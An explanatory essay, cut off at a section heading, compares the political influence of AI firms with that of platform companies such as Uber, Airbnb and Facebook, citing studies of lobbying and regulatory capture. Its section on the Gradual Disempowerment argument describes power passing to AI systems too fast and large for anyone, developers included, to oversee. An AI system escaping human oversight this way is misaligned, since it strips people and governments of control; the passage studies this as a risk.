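# How the political power of AI firms differs from that of the tech platforms

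## How platform companies gained political influence, and how to compare AI firms with them

The political power of AI firms is the influence that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have over laws, regulators and elections. These companies have a short political record, so people who try to predict their eventual influence usually start with older companies such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber. Those four grew into political actors during the platform era, roughly 2005 to 2022, when search, social media, online shopping and ride-hailing became part of daily life in the rich democracies. A platform, in this sense, is a business that connects people who want something, such as a car ride or an answer to a question, with people who supply it.

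Forecasts of AI firms' political power depend heavily on the precedent chosen, so forecasters who choose different precedents could give the same bill quite different odds of passing. Someone who expects AI firms to repeat the platforms' history will expect years of light regulation, occasional scandals, and customers who side with the companies. Someone who thinks an AI firm is closer to an electricity supplier will expect voters to want state control early on, because people rely on their electricity supplier and do not much like it. A third forecaster might start from arms manufacturers, whose fortunes depend on one very large customer.

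### Three kinds of business power

Political scientists had two standard explanations of why companies get what they want from governments. Instrumental power is the influence a business gets by deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns or hiring people with connections. Structural power is the influence it has because officials fear the economic harm if it invests less or leaves. For example, a governor who worries that a car plant will close may drop a new tax before the carmaker has complained about it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called the underlying threat a "punishing recoil mechanism", in which ordinary business decisions lead to less growth and fewer jobs without anyone having to organise the punishment.

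Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argued that neither explanation fitted the big platforms very well. The companies lobbied more each year, but they doubted that lobbying was the main source of the companies' influence. Structural power depends on officials believing a company's threat to withhold investment. Culpepper and Thelen pointed out that Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and that no one expected either company to stop investing in its own product because of unfavorable regulation. Officials instead feared their own voters, who would resent any rule that spoiled a service they relied on. Culpepper and Thelen called this third kind of influence platform power.

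Culpepper and Thelen's point about investment applies to Google and Facebook but not much beyond them. Amazon is a large employer, and American cities competed hard for its second headquarters. When California passed a law after the 2008 financial crisis to tax online sales, Amazon spent millions on a referendum campaign with the slogan "More Jobs Not Taxes", and one of its vice-presidents talked about unemployment and investment in the state. Amazon called off the referendum once legislators agreed to delay the tax by a year. The company had a great many customers and was making the public an argument about jobs, so it is hard to say which kind of power won the delay. Culpepper and Thelen concede something close to this in a footnote, calling instrumental and structural power analytically distinct but closely intertwined in practice.

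### From a popular app to a cautious politician

Platform power starts with economic scale. A company needs enough users for politicians to find many of them among their own voters. It does not need a monopoly, and a large market share alone does not give it platform power.

The next requirement is that people make the service part of their daily routine. Culpepper and Thelen describe users' appreciation as verging on dependence, and they think the smartphone contributes a good deal to this by giving the company direct access to each user. They use older companies to show why both appreciation and dependence matter. Americans depended on U.S. Steel but felt no affection for it, while people love Lego but could live without it. Electricity customers depend on their supplier completely, so they want the state to monitor its prices, which puts them on the same side as regulators. At least in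 the years Culpepper and Thelen were writing about, users of platforms such as Amazon and Google felt that the companies had freed them from inconveniences like trips to the shop and overpriced taxis, and they saw regulators as people who might take that benefit away.

Officials don't want to be blamed for ending next-day delivery, so they leave certain proposals alone without the company having to ask. Platform power resembles structural power in this respect, since both depend mostly on what politicians expect to happen. The difference is that platform power rests on the fear of angry voters rather than of a closed factory.

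This makes platform power hard to observe. Scholars of structural power often look for cases where business got its way despite substantial opposition from the government or the public, and platforms mostly don't fit because the public supported them. A sceptic could fairly say that a company which gets what it wants because voters want it too has a popular product but no special power. Culpepper and Thelen reply that the same person holds different views as a consumer and as a citizen, and that using a platform leads people to think as consumers. They cite an experiment in Japan in which prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9% compared with a control group. If such a small prompt can change opinion on trade, a service that people use ten times a day may well affect how they think about regulating it. But this is an inference from trade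 policy, and Culpepper and Thelen say that their work is mainly conceptual, with recent cases chosen to illustrate it.

### Uber's riders and Airbnb's guests

The clearest example is New York in July 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio and the City Council wanted to hold down the number of for-hire cars while the city studied congestion. Their bill would have limited companies like Uber and Lyft to 1% growth a year, Fortune (2015) reported. About 20,000 of the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles were Uber cars. According to Quartz, Uber complained that the cap would let it add only 201 cars in the next year, about 1% of its existing total and fewer than were joining in a week. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reported that Uber also had 2 million members in the city and was gaining 25,000 a week.

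On 16 July Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its New York app, which showed riders the waits they could expect if the proposed cap passed (Fortune, 2015). In the app, Uber also told them to email the mayor and the council and to "Say 'NO' to de Blasio's Uber!" (The Washington Times, 2015). It used the same tactic in other places. Culpepper and Thelen, following other scholars of the company, consider the tactic clever because customers rarely organise themselves, and an in-app button lets Uber organise them while controlling the message. On 22 July, a day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the cap.

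It is hard to say how much of that was due to the button. Uber had also bought television advertisements, staged a protest, sent out mailers attacking politicians who favoured the cap, and hired David Plouffe, a former adviser to Barack Obama, to run its politics. WNYC reported that some of its consultants had worked on an earlier campaign that beat de Blasio over charter schools, and that the new advertisements followed the same plan, with the message that a cap would hurt non-white New Yorkers. The state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, took Uber's side. Most of this is instrumental power, and a rich company with no riders could have paid for much of it. Fortune (2015) reported that when the mayor's poll ratings slipped a few weeks later, one of his aides attributed much of the drop to Uber's campaign, though an aide has an obvious motive to blame the campaign rather than the mayor. Still, the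 advertisements could appeal to the many New Yorkers who already used Uber and could imagine losing it.

The victory lasted only until August 2018, when the council passed a cap. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, studied the regulation of Uber in New York and found that the actors' success depended on whether they could mobilise a broad coalition. On that reading, users are one possible part of a coalition, and a company with their support can still lose to a broader coalition.

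Tzur (2017), in *Uber Über Regulation?*, found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing companies. Established interests such as the taxi trade slowed acceptance somewhat, but regulators seemed to prefer the new companies to the old ones. This is consistent with platform power, but also with a simpler explanation, that city officials thought the taxis were bad. Companies that deal in information have tried Uber's method too. Good Authority, a political science site, described Google using its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

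Airbnb is the better test, because it had a popular product and happy customers and still lost. In New York, hotel unions, hotel owners, affordable-housing advocates, tenants and older residents formed an alliance called Share Better, which ran a $3 million campaign against the loss of homes to tourist lets. Airbnb tried to rally its hosts, but too late. Its guests could not help because they lived all over the country and the world, so New York council members did not depend on their votes. Much the same happened in San Francisco, New Orleans, Seattle and Berlin, and many of the company's most lucrative markets adopted some mix of registration rules, limits on the length of stays and arrangements for collecting tax.

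Airbnb then looked for a government whose voters included its guests. It took its case to the European Union, where a traveller from Lyon and a flat in Barcelona fall under the same authority. It won rulings from the European Commission that let platforms withhold data from city governments and that require cities to get the Commission's approval before limiting the number of lets. A representative of a consumer group complained that officials in Brussels often treated Airbnb as the voice of consumers. Culpepper and Thelen conclude from the contrast with Uber that users protect a company only from politicians whom those users elect. An AI firm would therefore have little such protection if most of its customers lived outside the country that regulates it, or outside the county where it wants to build.

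### When users stop defending the company

Culpepper and Thelen use the term "permissive consensus" for the public's passive goodwill towards platforms. Such goodwill leaves a company free to act until an issue turns people against it. Students of the European Union coined the term to describe the decades when voters vaguely favoured European integration and left the decisions to their leaders. That period ended around the time of the Maastricht Treaty, which set up the single currency and so linked integration to arguments about public spending and borrowing that people already cared about.

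They expect this goodwill to fail when an issue sets users directly against the company, or when events make people think as citizens rather than consumers and ask what the company is doing to the country, even if it treats them well.

Facebook's trouble in 2018 fits the first and to some extent both. When news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' personal data, people who had thought of the service as free saw that they had been giving up their data in exchange for it. (The Snowden disclosures of 2013 had a similar effect on the platforms in Europe.) California then passed a sweeping online privacy law that went from draft to statute in a week. Lawmakers were also trying to get ahead of a ballot measure on the same subject, for which a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had organised the signatures. In an interview with Grossmann (2026),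 *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper used this case as an example of how public anger creates an opportunity that somebody with a worked-out proposal then has to use.

Much unattractive conduct never brings about either condition. Culpepper and Thelen cite Amazon's warehouses, where harsh working practices make fast delivery possible. Customers benefit from those practices and would have to blame themselves as well as the company, so they mostly ignore them.

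The best evidence for the second condition is Uber in Scandinavia. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions focused on tax, arguing that Uber's prices were low because its drivers did not declare their income. The largest union paid for a series of comic videos about a man called "Poul Uberman", whose relatives and workmates repeatedly told him that his new service was undermining the welfare state. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, found that taxi operators, unions and the tax authorities in Sweden similarly appealed to the public as taxpayers. Sweden eventually barred Uber's cheapest service, which used unlicensed drivers, and adapted its taxi rules so that the rest of the business could continue.

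In Thelen's German case, the national taxi association challenged Uber through regulators and the courts almost at once, before the company had many riders to call on for support. In the United States, Uber spread from city to city and built a following while its legal position was still doubtful, then confronted city councils with voters who would miss the service. The product was much the same in both countries. So a company has platform power only once people are in the habit of using its product, and a government that acts early may never face that power.

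A platform's political influence also depends on which institution makes the decision. In 2015 Facebook offered Indians a free package of basic internet services. When critics objected that the package favoured services Facebook had approved, the company spent $45 million on publicity and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator accused Facebook of turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against the plan. Because courts and specialised agencies do not stand for election, Culpepper and Thelen expected judges and competition authorities to be the platforms' most dangerous opponents in the long run. They were doubtful about consumers, whose anger fades.

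Experiments provide some support for the claim that scandals change public opinion. Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, have surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries over almost a decade. The surveys included experiments in which some respondents read real published articles about corporate scandals. Lee told Grossmann that people who read the articles became more supportive of regulating companies than those who had not, fairly consistently across industries and countries. He was surprised that stories focused on individual victims worked no better than plain accounts of what the company had done. The experiments don't show whether such shifts in opinion lead to new laws, and Culpepper himself cites the 2018 loosening of American banking rules as a case where business regained part of what it had lost after a scandal.

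Some researchers doubt that platforms were as strong as this literature implies. In *The politics of Uber*, Valdez (2022) compared New York, Madrid and Berlin and found that the company often adapted to local rules while continuing to contest them, a pattern Valdez calls "contentious compliance". Valdez argues that Uber's power comes from its position as an intermediary between many different groups, and that existing regulation shapes that power from the start. If that is right, forecasters who treat the platform era as a series of corporate victories overestimate how powerful platforms were, and their comparisons will make AI firms look weaker than they are.

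### Which companies count as AI firms

An AI firm is a company whose main business is building or selling the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and Microsoft do not quite fit this definition because they have large older businesses in advertising, software and cloud computing. But they build or sell advanced models on such a scale that they should count both as AI firms and as platform-era companies with twenty years or more of political experience.

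Even AI firms with no platform of their own have platform companies as investors, suppliers or both. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) traces the money for advanced AI to data from the users of consumer products and to rent from cloud storage, and describes the labs OpenAI and DeepMind as proxies through which Microsoft and Google pursue it. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, likewise puts the companies that shaped the platform era at the centre of AI. "Proxy" is now too strong a word for OpenAI, because the two companies rewrote their agreement in April 2026 to make Microsoft a primary partner rather than an exclusive one, according to a timeline on the educational site KubeDojo. The same timeline lists Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as large partners of Anthropic.

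Some companies, such as Google, are both platform companies and AI firms, which makes it hard to attribute their political results to AI. Suppose Congress drops a bill on AI models that Google disliked. The cause might be the people who use Google's models, the far larger number who use its search engine, or a lobbying office that long predates the models. OpenAI and Anthropic provide clearer evidence, but there are only a few such companies and they have been in politics for only a few years. The overlap does make it possible to compare the same company before and after AI became central to its business. If Google starts to win or lose different political fights than it used to, its size and its lobbyists are less likely to be the reason.

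The date of the comparison also matters. Uber was winning a political fight against a mayor in 2015, while Facebook was apologising to the public in the spring of 2018. An AI firm can look weak compared with Uber at that time but strong compared with Facebook.

### When a difference matters politically

AI firms differ from platforms in many ways, most of which have no political consequences. For example, a chatbot writes a paragraph where a search engine lists links, but that difference alone doesn't make legislators more or less willing to vote for a bill. A difference counts as a disanalogy, a place where the platform precedent fails, if it changes the source, size or direction of political influence.

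The source of a company's political influence can be instrumental, structural or platform power. A change of source matters even when the company wins as often as before, because companies lose each kind of power for different reasons. A scandal can destroy a company's platform power within a month but barely reduce its structural power, because the factory or data centre is still there and officials still want it.

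The size of a company's political influence is how far the outcome moves from what officials would have done without the company. Uber and Airbnb drew on the same source of influence in New York, but Uber gained much more from it. Spending is a poor guide to the size of a company's influence, as Facebook found in India.

Until 2018, Facebook's users gave legislators a reason to leave the company alone, and then, for a while, a reason to act against it. A company's close relationship with a government can reverse in a similar way, giving the government influence over the company, if the company comes to need the government more than the government needs it.

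Two of these changes may already be under way, and the first concerns users. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that AI firms will lock their users in, because a system that knows more about a person serves that person better. It also reports that businesses building on the large models all complain about the cost of switching. But platform power requires users' affection as well as lock-in, and customers who complain about switching costs sound more like U.S. Steel's buyers than Uber's riders in 2015.

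The second concerns investment. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, a June 2026 podcast by Kempf (2026), Culpepper described an economy in which essentially all the growth was coming through American technology companies and their capital spending. He was explaining why a scandal in AI could be so large. But if he is right about the growth, officials have a reason to fear a fall in investment that they did not have with Google and Facebook in 2019, and structural power has returned. He also said that the public wanted guardrails on AI while the elite wanted to "let it rip", and that Americans hated data centres. A company in that position would have more structural power and less of the kind he and Thelen named.

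People who think the platforms are a poor precedent for AI firms usually point to one of five differences. Each could make AI firms more or less politically powerful than the platforms were.

| Proposed difference | How it could add to AI firms' influence | How it could reduce it | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Chatbots talk with very large numbers of people and could shift their opinions, including opinions about AI policy | Suspicion of hidden persuasion could make users think as citizens and ask for rules | Source |
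| Security | A government that wants the best models for defence may shield the firms that make them | The same government may decide that it cannot leave such firms to set their own terms | Direction |
| Compute and energy | Spending on data centres gives officials growth and jobs to lose | Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and cannot move once they stand | Source and direction |
| Wealth | New fortunes can pay for campaigns and lobbyists sooner than the platforms could | Visible fortunes attract resentment and give opponents an easy target | Size |
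| Public hostility | Fear of AI can persuade officials that they need the firms' expertise | Politicians can win votes by regulating companies that people dislike | Direction |

The five are connected. The data centres that give a firm structural power in Washington also draw objections from neighbours, and a fortune that funds a campaign can become the campaign's main issue.

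## The view that AI firms hold the same power Big Tech held

Some researchers think the precedent set by the tech platforms applies almost entirely to AI firms, because the companies that won the platform era own most of what an AI firm needs. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic are new companies in the same industry, and AI law will follow the pattern of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta got from governments before.

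The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, gives the fullest version of this view in *Artificial Power* (2025). According to the report, several challengers seemed ready to upset the market in early 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection. By 2025 the institute's list of key players was Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Inflection's chief executive had left to run Microsoft's AI division.

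### The cloud, the data and the route to customers

The AI Now Institute starts its explanation around 2012, when it became clear that giving existing algorithms more data and computing power greatly improved AI systems. The big technology companies had more of both than anyone else, and they quickly hired the people who could use them. Building bigger models then became the standard way to make progress, so newcomers needed the kind of data and computing power that the older companies already had.

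The first of these is the cloud, meaning data centres whose owners rent out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main providers. The second is data. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire* lists what the companies hold: Meta has Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp; Google has Gmail, Maps and its search engine; and Microsoft has LinkedIn and its office software. The companies have quietly changed their terms of use to let them train AI on this material, which grows more valuable as good public data runs short.

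The third is distribution. Google put its Gemini model into a search page that people already used, while a startup with an equally good model has to persuade them to go somewhere new. In 2025 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI was interested in buying it. The AI Now Institute took OpenAI's interest as evidence that even the best-known startup could not reach enough customers by itself.

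One objection is that models may become cheap enough for anyone to build. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17%. But shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. The AI Now Institute argued in its chapter on the AI market that cheap models help the companies that already have customers and data centres. Cloud companies can profit from computing while it is scarce, and sell more of it if it becomes cheap. One day's share prices are weak evidence for this argument, which is also hard to test because the same companies gain in either case. Still, it explains why a breakthrough by an outsider might not much change who owns the industry.

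### Buying computing with the supplier's money

OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft is the standard example of a startup's dependence. Microsoft provided the huge amount of computing power OpenAI needed at a fraction of the cost. In return, according to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI committed to spending billions on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of its future revenue. An investor in that position gets some of its money back as sales. In spring 2025, Microsoft was still entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and still had access to its intellectual property. Anthropic made deals with Google and Amazon, and the French company Mistral made one with Microsoft.

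Newcomers to the cloud business had a similar problem. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, depended almost entirely on business from Microsoft and other large companies it was supposed to compete with. In the British journal *Renewal*, Shearer and Davies call the ties that big technology companies form with startups through venture funding "often-predatory".

A startup's dependence matters politically only if it affects what the startup says, or avoids saying, to governments. The AI Now Institute offers one example. The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, said he would want to buy Chrome if Google had to sell it, and then, according to the institute, went out of his way to avoid annoying Google. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is one hostile reading of one man's remarks, and supporting the argument would take much more.

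Even in 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, but OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. The AI Now Institute itself described a shift from exclusive partnerships to "mutual dependence", and the April 2026 agreement continued that shift by ending Microsoft's exclusive position.

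The institute also wrote when the AI industry, in its view, lacked a consistent revenue stream. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with that income can make suppliers compete for its business and pay for its own lobbyists. It still needs somebody's data centres, because every chatbot answer uses computing power and more customers mean a larger cloud bill. Growth has therefore probably reduced the two firms' need for the platform companies' money more than their need for the machines. The ownership argument describes a small AI startup well, but is a weaker guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic will behave in Washington.

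### Familiar ways of influencing policy

The other evidence for continuity concerns the methods firms use to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

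| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research, or lending it computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about the GPT-4 model than about earlier ones |
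| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | |

Some of the experts compared AI firms to the tech platforms. Two traced the industry's arguments to a distrust of regulation that has been common in technology circles since the 1990s. One thought AI companies might copy Uber by disrupting the rules until officials had to legalise what they were doing. Another feared that enforcement agencies would neglect AI as they had neglected Facebook, which carried racially targeted housing advertisements for years because the agencies did not understand what was happening.

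These counts measure what informed people thought important after seeing a list, and don't directly measure influence. They are also almost three years old. Only four experts called donations an important channel, but the interviews took place before the industry's large super PACs existed. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that they had. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so unsuccessful lobbying does not count.

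Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, offer a theory of how such methods combine. They build on the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy change, which separates the problems that people worry about, the remedies that experts consider workable, and the political mood. In this account, a new policy becomes likely when somebody brings the three together. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies are active in all three. The companies fund research that identifies problems, sell governments technical remedies, and pay for lobbyists and political campaigns. They also control the technology itself, which Khanal and colleagues treat as a fourth element. The launch of ChatGPT then gave the companies an opening to gain more influence.

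Araz Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore in August 2026 that he and his co-authors, Khanal and Zhang, had expected Big Tech companies to clash more with governments as the companies grew. Instead, they saw the two sides settle into a "symbiosis" as officials came to rely on AI tools owned by the same few companies. He also said that a public backlash could still stop the companies from getting their way. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) likewise accept that institutions and politics limit what the companies achieve. Their theory covers where companies can exert influence, but not how often they succeed.

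### Counting tactics in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the same behaviour. They listed 27 methods in five groups and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 articles at random from a set their own experts had collected, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

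The most common method was trying to shape public discussion. The second was avoiding the law, which includes ignoring existing rules and adopting contentious readings of them, for example on copyright and privacy. The most frequent justification in the articles, at 16%, was that regulation stifles innovation. The platforms also made this argument over privacy.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 of the 100 articles and had no method in common for 35, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The results also depended on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The figures are therefore a better guide to the variety of methods than to how often companies use them.

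Birhane and colleagues also use the word "capture" far more loosely than Wei's team. Their list of methods includes hyping a technology and "playing victim", or complaining in public about unfair rules. By that standard, Airbnb's efforts to influence New York's housing policy counted as capture even while the company was losing. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address whether any of these methods changed a regulatory outcome.

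That gap is a serious problem for the continuity view, because even among the platforms, similar tactics had very different results, as with Uber and Airbnb in New York. The list of 27 methods also draws on studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Finding those methods in AI shows that AI firms behave like other large companies facing regulation, but it gives no particular reason to expect their political history to follow Google's rather than the tobacco companies'.

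The ownership argument has a similar gap, because platform power depends on users' goodwill as well as market share. The AI Now Institute says that employers and software companies have pushed AI on people, and that society has not welcomed it as useful. If so, AI firms may own everything AI requires and still lack that goodwill.

### When the companies ask for rules

Facebook asked governments to regulate it, as AI firms do, though people who think AI firms are a new kind of political actor often mention these requests. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and in February 2020 the company published a paper on how governments might regulate online content. Congress passed no general privacy law in the rest of the platform era.

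Some of the AI firms' requests go further than Facebook's did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development of their models within nine hours on 12 September 2026. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a US antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. Facebook's proposals in 2019 and 2020 did not include slowing down its main product. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it delays something, and ABC News warned in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

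Carney (2026) offered a less flattering explanation in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a conservative newspaper column, arguing that big business does not need to capture such regulations because it created them. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about companies' motives. One thought that some companies sincerely cared about public safety, while another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and burden their competitors. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of them doubted that AI companies were seeking such protection yet, since they had hardly begun to sell their products. That reason no longer holds, so Carney's explanation is more plausible now than it would have been in 2024.

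Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Meta's conduct in the summer of 2026 at least shows how much can depend on the details of a rule. Zuckerberg raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator in a mid-August call with President Trump, according to a Politico report described in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The two remaining options were a body funded by the companies it would oversee, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, and a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings. Constantin saw a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after contact with industry.

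The call may not have changed much, because Trump already wanted light regulation. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reported that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg had asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach rather than for an end to the plan. In October Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, went further and wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted the voluntary AI pledge Trump was promoting, though his short post gave no evidence (Khanna, 2026).

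### Predictions that could prove the view wrong

"The same power" is a slightly misleading name for this view, because Birhane's team and Khanal and colleagues both call the companies' influence unprecedented, so they evidently think it has grown. They claim that the same companies hold the power and use it in the same ways, which leads to some predictions that the rival views reject.

If the platform companies are the real source of influence, they should usually win when they disagree with OpenAI or Anthropic about a law. People who expect AI firms to become more powerful than the platforms were would disagree, because they think control of the best models brings influence regardless of who owns the data centres. The dispute over a national regulator could test these views. A weak, industry-run body would be close to what Meta reportedly wanted, whereas a binding limit on the pace of development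 would suggest that the labs had more influence.

If this view is right, Google and Meta should also do about as well in fights over AI as they did in fights over privacy and online content. People who expect AI firms to be weaker would disagree and look for cases where the same company, with the same lobbyists, loses on AI because voters dislike the technology.

The continuity view also implies a remedy, which is to separate cloud businesses from AI developers. This should reduce AI firms' political influence if they owe it to the companies that provide their computing power and bring them customers. But if the influence comes from the models, or from wealth that the labs now earn themselves, breaking up Google or Microsoft would leave OpenAI and Anthropic about as influential as before, and possibly more so.

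## The view that AI firms will be more powerful than the platforms

People who expect AI firms to gain more power than Google or Uber ever had are mostly thinking about future AI that could do nearly all paid work, including that of civil servants and soldiers. The platforms' power depends on politicians' fear of their voters. If governments no longer needed their citizens' labour, taxes or cooperation, they would have less reason to fear those citizens, and a company might not need popular support to get its way.

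In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about authoritarian governments armed with AI and then named AI companies as the next tier of risk, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job. A warning against one's own industry is more credible than a boast, though Amodei was also telling investors how powerful he thinks the product will be.

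### Technology companies as geopolitical powers

The best-known claim that technology companies rival governments predates ChatGPT. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* summarises the thesis, which Ian Bremmer, head of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published in 2021. He argued that a few companies own a growing share of the infrastructure that societies run on and write the rules of the digital world, and that as more of life moves online, they compete with states for influence. He called this order "technopolar". His main example was the response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used, before Congress or the courts had done much.

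These premises are all about platforms, so the 2021 thesis gives no reason to expect AI firms to be more powerful. Bremmer also conceded that the companies' servers, staff and money are in territory that states control. The power to ban a president from a website is much weaker than the power to decide which laws he signs.

He revised the thesis in 2025 in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, writing that his forecasts of a contest between companies and states had missed how far the two would merge. In his view, a handful of technology leaders now had growing influence over public policy in the United States, while in China the companies served the Communist Party. Like the AI Now Institute, he thought that only a few companies could build advanced AI. He also assumed that any rules governments wrote for today's models would be out of date before they took effect.

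Another of his new premises suggests the opposite. Bremmer thinks that AI and other frontier technologies cannot grow without state support, so the companies need good relations with Washington. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. But this kind of influence depends on keeping one politician's favour. Musk left the role within weeks of the article's publication and quarrelled publicly with Trump soon afterwards.

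A better example for the AI case is Musk's satellite network, Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion in 2022. When Ukraine asked for coverage in Crimea to support an attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind. A state that relies on a private supplier for something it cannot do itself has to accept the supplier's decisions. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal similarly argues that governments cannot easily do without AI laboratories, because the laboratories have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of those models' strengths and weaknesses.

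*Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, argues that the global internet is breaking up into rival blocs because states are trying to confront private AI firms, through measures such as export controls on chips and bans on foreign platforms. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, Bradford (2026) describes the companies as both powers with their own agendas and central assets for governments.

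### Why governments need their citizens

The most general argument for greater power does not depend on any company wanting to rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over governments, economies and culture through many small and individually sensible decisions to use AI. The part that bears on firms runs roughly as follows:

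1. Governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight.
2. AI could take over much of that work, and governments would then depend less on citizens.
3. Governments and companies will adopt AI anyway, because those that hold back will lose to rivals that don't.
4. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which will let them replace more workers and profit further.
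5. Citizens will therefore have less influence over their governments at the time when they most need protection from the companies.

Kulveit and colleagues base their claim about dependence on the work of the historian Charles Tilly and others who link the growth of political rights to what states needed from their populations. A government that wants a motivated army and an educated workforce has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect citizens more than elections do, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

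The platform era has many precedents for companies using profits to shape policy, but none for a government that no longer needs its people. Ride-hailing apps and search engines changed particular jobs but left governments just as dependent on taxing wages and recruiting staff. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and the rise of Google and Amazon did not change that. AI firms already lobby, and the race to adopt AI has begun, but citizens would lose their leverage over governments only if AI systems could replace most workers.

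Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, apparently because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the law is. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day, and an entirely retired population might be easier to ignore. Still, their case suggests that votes can protect people who have nothing else to bargain with, at least while officials carry out what voters decide.

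The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the government economic leverage over people who once had leverage over it. It would also leave the government dependent on the companies that paid the tax.

AI firms might not keep the power that citizens lose. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, including their developers. In that case, firms would be more powerful than the platforms for a while and then lose control along with everyone else. The whole sequence also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share.

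### The comparison with oil states

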